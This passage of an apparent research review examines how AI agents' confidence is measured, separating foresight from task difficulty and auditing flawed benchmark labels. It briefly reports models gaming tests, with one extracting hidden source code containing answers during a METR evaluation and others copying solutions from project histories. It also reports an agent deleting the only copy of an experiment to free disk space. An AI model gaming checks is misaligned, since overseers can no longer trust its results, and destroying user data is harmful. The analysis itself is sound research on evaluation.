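Zhang and colleagues then combined the seven other benchmarks into one set of 3,446 attempts and measured how much each group of features contributed. All 48 features together reached an AUROC of 0.843. The five features that describe the shape of the attempt were the weakest group, but they reached 0.783 alone. The number of steps and the amount of text in each step therefore provide most of the predictive power, much as total length did for Lin and colleagues.

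The 0.843 is also higher than the AUROC on any single benchmark. The best of the seven was 0.816, and most were below 0.76. Mixing the benchmarks probably raised it, as mixing simple and complicated trips did in the earlier example, because a model can get many of the added pairs right by recognising the type of question. Zhang and colleagues take the combined result as evidence that their features complement each other, which may be true, but the high AUROC is little evidence that an agent's confidence reveals its own mistakes.

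### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after each task. The agents were overconfident throughout. Some predicted 77% success but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. Calibration was best when the prompt told the reviewing model to look for bugs in the solution.

The estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than the usual review afterwards, even though the agent had seen more by then. The differences were not always significant. One would expect the opposite from the high AUROC for last-step confidence in the household tasks. One possible reason is that it is easy to see when a chore is finished, while a software fix can look right and still fail.

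Reconsidering a decision can also make an agent more confident without making it more likely to be right. When the agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* revised low-confidence actions, their confidence often rose more in failed attempts than in successful ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this difference to successful attempts starting with high confidence, which left little room for an increase. But they also describe cases in which the agent convinced itself that a wrong plan was right.

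Overconfidence late in a task appeared in all four of Lin and colleagues' runs with agents, so it doesn't seem to be specific to one model. The evidence on the best current models is thin, though. Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in their experiments, only on attempts of two or three steps. Their 50-step runs used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Kaddour and colleagues' tests included GPT-5.2-Codex, while the strongest models in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors.

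The result for estimates made beforehand poses the biggest problem for using AUROC to measure metacognition. Before starting, an agent has made no mistakes to notice, so it can only judge how hard the task looks and how well it usually does on such tasks. If these judgements are enough to match or beat the AUROC of a later review, an agent's AUROC across a mixed set of tasks may mostly measure how well it recognises hard ones.

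## Experiments that separate foresight from task difficulty

An agent can get a high AUROC just by recognising hard tasks. Counting pairs of successes and failures shows where such a score comes from. Suppose an agent tries two tasks ten times each. It solves the easy one nine times and states 90% confidence every time. It solves the hard one once and states 10% every time. Pairing each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures gives 100 pairs.

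| Successful attempt | Failed attempt | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task (90%) | Hard task (10%) | 81 | 81 |
| Easy task (90%) | Easy task (90%) | 9 | 4½ |
| Hard task (10%) | Hard task (10%) | 9 | 4½ |
| Hard task (10%) | Easy task (90%) | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC is 0.90, and the agent is perfectly calibrated. But the 18 pairs that compare two attempts at the same task all tie, so the AUROC within each task is 0.5. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case with the same numbers, in which an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten.

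### Four versions of AUROC

Hathidara points out that confidence at a step can match the outcome for three unrelated reasons. The task may be easy, the attempt may be near its end, or the attempt may be going well. Only the last involves foresight about the attempt, the ability to tell which of several attempts at the same task will succeed. To separate these reasons, Hathidara calculates four versions of AUROC. All four label each step with the final outcome of its attempt, but they differ in which steps they compare.

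| Score | What it compares | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one | Task difficulty, step number, foresight |
| Between-task | The same steps, after replacing each confidence with the average for its task | Mainly task difficulty |
| Within-task | Steps from successful and failed attempts at the same task | Step number, foresight |
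| Within-task at equal step number | The same step of successful and failed attempts at the same task | Foresight |

The within-task score is an average over tasks,

within-task AUROC = (1/M) Σ Aₛ,

where Aₛ is the AUROC for task s alone and M is the number of tasks with at least one success and one failure.

The between-task score can also reflect what the agent learns during its attempts, because a task's average includes confidences that the agent stated after seeing how those attempts were going. If confidence rises in the attempts that go well, tasks with many such attempts will have higher averages, even if the agent knew nothing about their difficulty at the start.

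Hathidara calculates the scores over all steps, over the first three steps and at the first step alone. At the first step, the agent has the same information in every attempt at a task and can only judge the action it has just chosen. A baseline that ranks steps only by their position scores exactly 0.5 there.

Pooled AUROC can't show how much of its value comes from foresight, because it contains so few comparisons within a task. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues write it as

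A_pooled = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross,

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task, A_cross is the AUROC for all other pairs, and A_within weights each task by its number of pairs. In the example above, w is 0.18. With 500 tasks and five successes and five failures at each, w would be 0.002. Raising A_within from 0.5 to 1 would then add only 0.001 to the pooled score if A_cross stayed the same. With a single attempt per task, which is the usual design, w is zero.

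When w is small, a high pooled score may still reflect more than task difficulty. An agent that could foresee every failure would rank attempts correctly both within and across tasks, so its pooled and within-task scores would both be 1. The pooled score alone can't distinguish that agent from one that only recognises hard tasks.

### The untrained agents

Hathidara tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 128 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld, with several attempts at each and a limit of 30 steps. The model succeeded in 20% of attempts.

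| Score | All steps | First three steps | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.740 | 0.689 | 0.562 |
| Pooled, step number alone | 0.817 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| Between-task | 0.884 | 0.825 | – |
| Within-task | 0.651 | 0.606 | 0.529 |
| Within-task, step number alone | 0.750 | – | 0.500 |
| Within-task at equal step number | 0.633 | – | – |

Over all steps, the step number predicts success better than the agent's confidence does, as in Lin and colleagues' runs on the same kind of task. This holds even among attempts at the same task, because failed attempts run longer. In the first three steps, the step number does not predict success, but the agent's confidence still separates tasks well (0.825), though it separates attempts at the same task only slightly better than chance (0.606).

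The 0.606 comes from 20 tasks, because the agent failed every attempt at 90 others and succeeded in every attempt at the remaining 18. The 95% interval runs from 0.515 to 0.696, so the agent's early foresight could be anywhere from negligible to moderate.

Pooled AUROC can favor the model with less evidence of foresight. In the first three steps, a 14-billion-parameter version of the model had a higher pooled AUROC than the smaller version (0.722 against 0.689), but its within-task AUROC was lower (0.456 against 0.606) and compatible with chance.

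Both models showed some foresight. With the task and step number held equal, their scores over all steps were 0.633 and 0.616, and both intervals exclude 0.5. For the larger model, this signal must come mostly from later steps, after the agent has seen some results of its actions.

### Training as a test of a measure

Rahnev tested measures of people's metacognitive sensitivity by making their confidence ratings worse and checking that the scores fell. Training an agent allows the opposite test, because a valid measure should rise if the agent learns to predict its outcomes better. Comparing the four scores then shows what kind of prediction it has learned.

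Ordinary training doesn't provide this test, because it rewards only success. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), a study of single answers, notes that such a reward does nothing to discourage confident errors. The standard remedy is a proper scoring rule, a reward that is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability. Hathidara uses the Brier score for this, with the reward

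1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the confidence at a step and Y is 1 if the whole attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is 20%, the agent earns 0.35 on average by stating 90%, 0.75 by stating 50% and 0.84 by stating 20%.

The training method, GRPO, has the agent attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that earn more than the group's average reward. Hathidara ran 120 rounds, each with six attempts at each of four tasks. The attempts also supply the outcome labels, so nobody has to judge individual steps. The agent's total reward covered task success, confidence and a correctly formatted number.

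All four versions of the reward added another term to the Brier score. Two added a "spread" term, which is highest at 50% and keeps confidence away from 0 and 100%. The other two added a "dispersion" term, which rewards confidences that differ from the group's average. One version of each kind, labeled "balanced", also gave successes and failures equal weight. A control agent received rewards for success and formatting but not for accurate confidence, which shows what training changes without an incentive to predict outcomes.

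### An earlier warning about hard tasks

Training raised the pooled score but not the within-task score. The table shows the changes in AUROC over the first three steps, compared with the untrained 7B agent.

| Reward | Pooled | Between-task | Within-task | Tasks behind the within-task figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only (control) | +0.019 | +0.033 | −0.054 | 8 |
| Brier, spread | +0.072 | +0.037 | −0.059 | 12 |
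| Balanced Brier, spread | +0.076 | +0.032 | −0.026 | 11 |
| Brier, dispersion | +0.101 | +0.072 | −0.092 | 7 |
| Balanced Brier, dispersion | +0.048 | +0.023 | −0.031 | 13 |

All four pooled gains from the confidence rewards are statistically significant, and the control's gain is not. Before the evaluation, Hathidara chose the within-task score for the first three steps as the main test and set a criterion for success, which no version of the reward met.

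The within-task changes are based on very few tasks, because a task counts only if the trained and untrained agents each sometimes solved it and sometimes failed. A small gain is therefore still possible. But comparing the scores without matching the tasks would have been misleading. With the dispersion reward, within-task AUROC fell by 0.092 on the seven tasks included in both scores, although the unmatched scores rose from 0.606 to 0.661.

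In the one comparison that points the other way, the agent with the dispersion reward beat the control by 0.127 within tasks, with an interval that excludes zero. That figure comes from five tasks, and Hathidara reports about a hundred such differences, so we'd expect around five to look significant by chance. When the step number was also held equal, no reward produced a significant change from the untrained agent.

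The agent learned to recognise hard tasks sooner. In a check on 64 tasks with the randomness in its word choice removed, the untrained agent began every task with a confidence of exactly 50%. After training, its initial confidence depended on the task, and the pooled AUROC at the first step rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. The within-task AUROC at that step remained compatible with chance.

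Hathidara traces this to the training method. When all six attempts at a task fail, nothing distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one, and the reward lowers confidence at every step, including the first.

After training, the agent recognised hard tasks sooner, but its early confidence sorted tasks no better overall. If it had attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, 36% of the attempts would have succeeded before training and 35% to 36% afterwards. However, among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% afterwards.

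### Calibration improved because confidence fell

The improvement in calibration looks much larger. Over all steps, the calibration error fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054.

Most of that improvement required only learning the base rate of success. Failed attempts were longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful ones. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.054, about as good as the trained agents, whose average confidence had fallen from 48% to between 8% and 16%. In the first three steps, where 20% of steps belonged to successful attempts, always stating 20% would give a Brier score of 0.161. The trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157, so their estimates for those steps were slightly more informative than the base rate.

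The extra terms in the reward probably explain why some agents remained more overconfident than others. With the spread term at the weight Hathidara used, an agent whose chance of success is p earns the most by stating a confidence of (p + 0.2)/1.4 instead of p, so an agent that is certain to fail earns the most by stating 14%. Average confidence was 16% with the spread term and about 8% with the dispersion term.

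Hathidara also trained agents on recorded attempts, and this produced larger gains in the pooled score.

| Environment | Untrained | Trained | Step number and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

The recordings contain only one attempt at each task, which is too few to calculate within-task scores. After Hathidara removed the part of confidence that step number and output length could predict, the trained scores were 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811. The WebShop result is the most impressive, but it is based on about 20 successful steps.

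The form of the reward had little effect on AUROC. On WebShop, six rewards for confidence gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, with overlapping intervals. One depended only on the order of the confidences, and another was not a proper scoring rule.

### An unexplained gain in text adventures

When Hathidara repeated the live training in TextWorld, using the Brier reward with the spread term, within-task AUROC did rise. On tasks shared with the untrained agent, it rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three, and both intervals exclude zero. The gain disappeared when all steps were included.

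Over the first three steps, within-task AUROC was 0.476 for the untrained agent, 0.506 for the trained agent and 0.517 for the control agent, which had no incentive to state accurate confidence. The control's score casts doubt on what would otherwise be the best evidence that an agent can learn foresight about its attempts. The trained agent's score is also close to chance, so training may have removed a tendency to give failed attempts higher confidence than successful ones without creating a useful signal.

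Formatting could be responsible. When an agent doesn't state a number, the analysis counts its confidence as 50%, so learning to state one every time can change the AUROC. Hathidara compared the agents at a point in training when they stated numbers about equally often. Neither formatting nor the confidence reward had an effect distinguishable from zero, and the cause remains unresolved.

Live training on WebShop couldn't separate foresight from task difficulty because the agent almost never succeeded there, so only two or three tasks had both successes and failures. On ALFWorld, the 14B model's pooled AUROC rose by 0.032 after training, which could be chance, and too few tasks had both outcomes for a within-task result.

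These results come from small models of a single family acting in text simulations. Each version of the live training ran only once, so a different random start might have given different results. Within one run, the early within-task score went from 0.603 to 0.649 to 0.585 at successive checkpoints, changes as large as most of the effects in the table. The failure to find a within-task gain is therefore weak evidence about what larger models, or a reward that contrasts attempts at the same task, could achieve.

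No one seems to have independently replicated the training experiment yet. According to Hathidara, the closest earlier methods train confidence against the correctness of the current answer or step. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang and colleagues use final outcomes, but they fit a separate model to finished attempts and leave the agent unchanged. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) rewards an agent at each turn for stating beliefs that match those a simulator calculates from the evidence so far. This target avoids the effect of luck on the final outcome, but it is available only where a simulator can calculate it.

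### The same gap in other studies

Several groups have found the same gap between pooled and within-task scores without training an agent's confidence. Most of them test outside predictors, programs that read an agent's work and estimate whether it will fail.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 recorded attempts, mostly at programming tasks, with repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task. In the two collections for which they report the overall figure, over 99.9% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROC compared attempts at different tasks. A reference score based only on how often the agent failed each task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945.

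Work on single answers shows the gap isn't specific to agents. Bulut rebuilt a published method that uses a model's internal activity after its first four tokens to predict whether it will solve a mathematics problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examined how much more likely each token a model wrote was than the next most likely one.

| Prediction | Pooled | Within-task |
|---|---|---|
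| Programming, Llama-3 agents, after 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Programming, Llama-3 agents, after 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Programming, Qwen3-Coder-480B, after 2 to 20 turns | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
| Mathematics, internal activity after 4 tokens | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| Single answers, certainty about tokens | 0.799 | 0.583 |

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) also reports both scores and treats the gap between them as the part of pooled AUROC that comes from ranking problems against each other. None of these studies scores an agent's stated chances of success while it works, so they confirm the weakness in the measure but not Hathidara's result about training.

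A within-task score can also be confounded if the attempts come from different models. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) compared seven models that had each tried the same 500 programming tasks once. Its predictors reached a within-task AUROC of about 0.61, but the model's identity alone gave 0.72. When the weaker of two models succeeded and the stronger one failed, the predictors did worse than chance (0.42), apparently because they had learned to recognise the models by their style of work. Hathidara avoids this problem by comparing only attempts by the same agent.

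### How early an attempt's outcome becomes predictable

The low within-task scores might mean that there is little to foresee. Shi and Assunção estimate that when two Llama models repeat the same tasks, task difficulty accounts for 53% of the variation in outcomes and differences between repeated runs account for 42%. Outcomes therefore vary a great deal between attempts at the same task, but some of that variation may be luck that no observer could predict early on.

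Much of the variation in outcome between attempts at the same task is predictable by the end of an attempt. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) collected 50 attempts per task from each of three models, in customer service, tool use and medical diagnosis. Simple programs trained on about 33 labelled attempts at a task distinguished successes from failures among its remaining attempts, with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.95 for the best program in each setting. Unlike an agent judging itself, these programs read the whole attempt and were trained on the outcomes of other attempts at the same task.

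Agents' own confidence also becomes informative late in a task. *Last Step Matters* tested five models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters on long research tasks. The models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end but no more than 0.60 halfway through. These scores pool different tasks, so the within-task figures could be lower.

The researchers think this happens because agents often abandon one line of search for another. On one set of web-browsing questions, 87% of attempts contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 switches. Confidence stated before a switch refers to a plan that the agent later drops. The correlation between stated confidence and success stayed below 0.15 before the last switch, but was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The same pattern appeared among tasks of similar difficulty.

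Early prediction may not get easier as agents improve. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found lower within-task prediction scores for more capable models (a correlation of −0.66). The score was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. This may be because weaker agents fail more visibly, though the models also differ in other ways.

Knowledge of tasks helps in choosing what to attempt, but stopping an attempt early requires foresight about that attempt. In replays of recorded attempts with a budget of two million tokens, choosing tasks by estimated difficulty and token use solved 162, while attempting them in order solved 53. In the same researchers' simulations, early stopping began to help only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million. Early in an attempt, the monitors they tested reached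 0.50 to 0.55. On the much simpler tasks in ALFWorld, Hathidara's trained agents reached 0.59 to 0.66 in their first three steps.

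## Audits of the outcomes that confidence is scored against

AUROC compares confidence with recorded outcomes, so errors in those outcomes can make an agent's confidence look more or less informative than it is. In programming benchmarks, the outcomes come from tests run on the agent's code. Recent audits found that many of these tests reject correct code and some accept incorrect code.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

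In SWE-bench, an agent must write a fix for a reported problem in an open-source project without seeing the tests that determine whether the fix works. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each candidate. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of them that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws.

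In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details that the description doesn't mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that nobody asked for, such as fixes for three bugs when the description covers only one.

OpenAI deliberately audited problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the 500, but they probably account for a much larger share of a strong model's failures, because such a model solves most of the others.

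OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and human engineers identified 249 (34.1%). Some tests check too little and let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers considered the main flaw in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

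Neither audit measures how many verdicts are wrong, because an agent can fail a broken task with a fix that is actually wrong, or pass it by guessing what the tests require. The pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3% by the time of the second audit, which leaves about 144 failures. Even the lower count of broken tasks is 200, so the model must have passed some of them. Memory may help models do this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a required parameter that it remembered from the software's release notes.

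Human verdicts are not always right either. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, pairs of annotators agreed on the outcome of 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. But in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 seemingly successful runs from another human-labelled collection and judged 8 to be failures. In one, the agent had to find a product pictured in a desktop screenshot but chose one pictured in a mobile screenshot. With only 30 runs checked, the true share of failures among such seemingly successful runs could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%.

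### How wrong labels shrink AUROC

Let a be the share of labelled successes that really failed, and b the share of labelled failures that really succeeded. Suppose the label errors are unrelated to confidence, so a success that the tests reject is as likely to have high confidence as any other success. The table shows the effect on the pairs behind an AUROC of 0.80 when a is 5% and b is 30%.

| The "success" was really a | The "failure" was really a | Share of pairs | AUROC of these pairs |
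|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | 66.5% | 0.80 |
| Success | Success | 28.5% | 0.50 |
| Failure | Failure | 3.5% | 0.50 |
| Failure | Success | 1.5% | 0.20 |

The weighted average is 0.695. For any true AUROC, A, the same sum gives

A_observed = (1 − a)(1 − b)A + ½(1 − a)b + ½a(1 − b) + ab(1 − A),

which simplifies to

A_observed − ½ = (1 − a − b)(A − ½).

The AUROC's distance from 0.5 therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − a − b, which is 0.65 here. An agent whose confidence separated successes from failures perfectly would have a measured AUROC of only 0.825. Researchers who know a and b can divide the measured distance by this factor to recover the true AUROC, but this also makes the margin of error about 1.5 times as large.

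The same tests distort AUROC more as agents improve. Suppose the tests reject 20% of correct fixes and never accept a wrong one. If an agent really solves 20 of 100 tasks, the tests reject 4 correct fixes, which make up 5% of the 84 labelled failures. If it solves 80, the tests reject 16, which make up 44% of the 36 labelled failures. A true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.79 for the weak agent and 0.67 for the strong one. Someone comparing the two could easily conclude that stronger agents are worse at telling their correct fixes from their wrong ones.

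A language model judge can be worse. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked six models whether finished runs contained a mistake and compared the answers with human labels. The table gives approximate error shares for two of the judges, calculated from their reported precision and recall, and the AUROC that would result if the errors were unrelated to confidence.

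| Judge | Type of task | Wrong "successes" (a) | Wrong "failures" (b) | A true AUROC of 0.80 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Software | 29% | 39% | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 46% | 34% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | Computer terminal | 25% | 21% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer terminal | 32% | 16% | 0.66 |

### When label errors depend on confidence

The formula does not hold if the errors fall mostly on high-confidence or mostly on low-confidence attempts. Suppose an agent has 100 successes and 100 failures. It states high confidence in 60 of the successes and 20 of the failures, and low confidence in the rest, which gives a true AUROC of 0.70. The tests then wrongly reject 30 of the successes.

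| Successes that the tests reject | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 30 at random | 0.65 |
| 30 with low confidence | 0.85 |
| 30 with high confidence | 0.52 |

Tests that reject working fixes could plausibly push an agent's measured AUROC in either direction. If the tests require a particular function name that the task description doesn't mention, the agent has no reason to doubt a working fix, so these errors may fall on confident attempts and lower its AUROC. If the description is vague, the agent may notice the ambiguity and state low confidence. The tests then reject the attempts it doubted, which raises its AUROC above the true value. The higher score is fair if the agent was estimating its chance of passing the tests.

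Cheating causes a similar problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

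| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It did not report an AUROC, but the same choice about how to score cheating could change one considerably. Suppose an agent has 50 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 20 cheating attempts. It states high confidence in 40 of the honest successes, 9 of the honest failures and all of the cheating attempts, and low confidence in the rest. Its AUROC is 0.61 if cheating counts as failure, 0.75 if the cheating attempts are excluded and 0.78 if cheating counts as success. The right choice depends on whether the agent was estimating its chance of passing the tests or of doing the task as intended.

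### Finding the step that caused the failure

Step labels are harder to get right than outcome labels. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failed runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The paper's best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

Later benchmarks, such as Traverse by Rahman and colleagues, use longer runs and newer models. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrajErrBench, and *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 labelled failed runs with an average of 156 steps. Most of these benchmarks report human agreement as kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

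| Benchmark | Human agreement on the step | Best automated result, exact step |
|---|---|---|
| TrajErrBench, customer service and similar tasks | Kappa 0.91 | 53% |
| TrajErrBench, software | Kappa 0.67 | 24% |
| Traverse, computer terminal | Kappa 0.73 | 32% |
| Traverse, software | Kappa 0.73 | 27% |
| LongRCA Bench | Same step in 40% of pairs | 24% |

The Traverse results are for general-purpose models, and a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained for the task did better. The benchmarks also define the target differently. Traverse marks the first mistake even if the agent later recovers, while LongRCA Bench marks the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. In LongRCA Bench, 38% of pairs of human labels were more than 20 steps apart.

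One difficulty is that a failed run usually contains many errors. Qi and colleagues found 381 errors in a sample of 50 failed runs, but only 50 of those errors were critical. The agents later repaired 62% of the others.

Misplaced error labels can make step confidence look almost useless. Suppose 100 failed runs have 40 steps each, with one error per run, and a judge finds the right step in 25 of them. Of the 100 steps it marks as errors, 75 are correct. The 75 errors it missed make up 2% of the remaining steps. A true step AUROC of 0.80 would then appear as 0.57. The drop is smaller if the judge usually picks a neighbouring step where the agent's confidence was similar.

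Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro was built by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping only those in which the error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. But Zhang and colleagues found that the runs average only 7.5 steps, and inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own.

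### Restarting the agent to find where it failed

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested step labels against what agents do. They took 47 failed attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, recreated the state after various steps, and let the agent continue many times from each state. As with the rollouts described earlier, the share of continuations that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success at that point. The method used an average of 331 continuations per failed attempt.

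Four OpenAI models then read the failed attempts and marked the first mistake in each. Only 7 of their 162 labels fell where the chance of success had dropped most. Shen and colleagues tested 95 of the labelled steps directly, and the chance of success did not drop at 64 of them. A human annotator did only somewhat better, with no drop at 5 of 10 tested steps. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful attempts.

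These results don't prove that the labelled steps were correct. Many estimates used only 16 continuations before a step and 16 after it, so a real drop in the success rate from 50% to 40% would appear as no drop about a third of the time. The method also measures each action against the agent's usual behaviour. If an agent makes the same mistake in nearly every attempt, its chance of success is already low before the step and hardly falls when it makes the mistake.

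Often, no single step may be responsible for a failure. In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success fell gradually, and no single drop accounted for half of the loss. When Shen and colleagues simulated their method on the measured curves, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time.

The measured curves were nevertheless useful for deciding when to restart. In a calculation based on them, restarting when a fresh attempt had a clearly better chance of success raised expected success from 44% to 57%. Expected success fell by 3 to 8 percentage points when the restart came at the step a judge had marked.

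### Late and missing outcomes

An agent that reaches its step limit might have succeeded with more steps, but evaluators usually record a failure. In the human-labelled collection that the expert rechecked, annotators had marked as failures 94% of the 707 runs that exceeded the step limit. In Shen and colleagues' main experiment, 31% of the continuations ran out of steps. When the researchers repeated ten of the curves with a full budget at each restart, the step with the largest drop moved by more than three steps in four of them. The benchmark scores only confidence in finishing a task within the limit, not confidence in eventually finishing it.

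Some researchers remove runs with disputed or uninformative outcomes. LongRCA Bench leaves out infrastructure failures, and *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) drops runs that failed only because a service timed out. This makes sense for finding an agent's mistakes, but a traveller who wants to know whether a trip booking will succeed also cares about booking sites that crash. Removing runs can also leave gaps in the data. When METR left out the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it had no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to its estimate.

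Missing outcomes don't always distort AUROC. Suppose 80 of 100 trips succeed, and travellers report every failure but only half of the successes. If reporting is otherwise unrelated to the agent's confidence, AUROC stays the same on average, because it doesn't depend on the ratio of successes to failures. But the apparent success rate falls from 80% to 67%, so a well-calibrated agent would look overconfident.

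Checking only the bookings in which the agent had low confidence changes the result. If the agent states only "high" or "low", all the checked bookings have the same confidence, and its AUROC falls to 0.5. Counting every trip without a reported failure as a success also causes errors. If 20 of the 100 trips fail but the office hears about only 10 of those failures before it closes the evaluation, 10 of its 90 recorded successes are wrong. An AUROC of 0.80 is then measured as 0.77.

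A run scored as solved can also turn out later to have caused damage. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and deleted the largest folder it could find. The project passed its check, so the run counted as solved, but the folder had contained the only copy of a long-running experiment. Their safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible, across all runs, including some that benchmarks had scored as solved. High confidence in such a run is scored as correct until someone discovers the damage.

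Several benchmarks show a delay between an error and its consequences. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* marks the step that caused a failure and the step where it first became visible. In LongRCA Bench, half of the runs continued for at least 48 steps after the decisive error. Rahman and colleagues found that the last step looked correct in 84% of failed software and terminal runs, so an agent that judged only its latest action would often miss the failure. But in all three benchmarks the delay occurs within the run, so evaluators can judge the result once the agent stops. By contrast, the Tokyo traveller discovered the wrong hotel date two days after the agent reported the trip as booked.

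## What a validation study for agents would have to do

A study of agents' metacognitive sensitivity would have to show that its measure tracks the agent's self-knowledge and not task difficulty, attempt length or errors in the outcome labels. Researchers have tried most of the necessary tests separately, some on people and some on agents. A single study could combine them and add a few that are missing.

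### Choosing what the confidence should predict

An agent could report its step confidence, its outcome confidence, or its estimate of the benefit of handing its task to a human. The study has to choose one of these and ask the agent for exactly that number.

The benefit of handing over is an example of intervention advantage. Lin and colleagues define it, for an intervention i after the history h_t, as

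A_i(h_t) = E[U | do(i), h_t] − E[U | continue, h_t],

where U is the value of the result and E is the average over everything that might happen next. Two bookings with the same risk of failure can have very different intervention advantages. In this invented example, a success is worth 100 points and a human's time costs 10.

| Problem | Success if the agent continues | Success if a human takes over | Intervention advantage |
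|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong hotel date, room still changeable | 20% | 90% | +60 points |
| Non-refundable flight to the wrong city, already paid | 20% | 25% | −5 points |

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured such differences in ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks described earlier. They replayed an agent's attempt up to a chosen step and then ran each option from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. A model that predicted failure had an AUROC of 0.74. But among steps with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was the best option at 46% and quitting at 48%.

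Recalibration reduced the calibration error of an agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but it left the order of the confidence scores unchanged and didn't improve the decisions. Training the same kind of model to predict the payoff from handing over, instead of the chance of failure, did improve them. The average loss compared with the best option fell from 0.513 to 0.094.

Those tests used an ideal expert. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the expert, a controller trained on the payoffs handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%, while one that reacted to the risk of failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The distinction mattered less on two sets of reasoning questions, where the gains were small.

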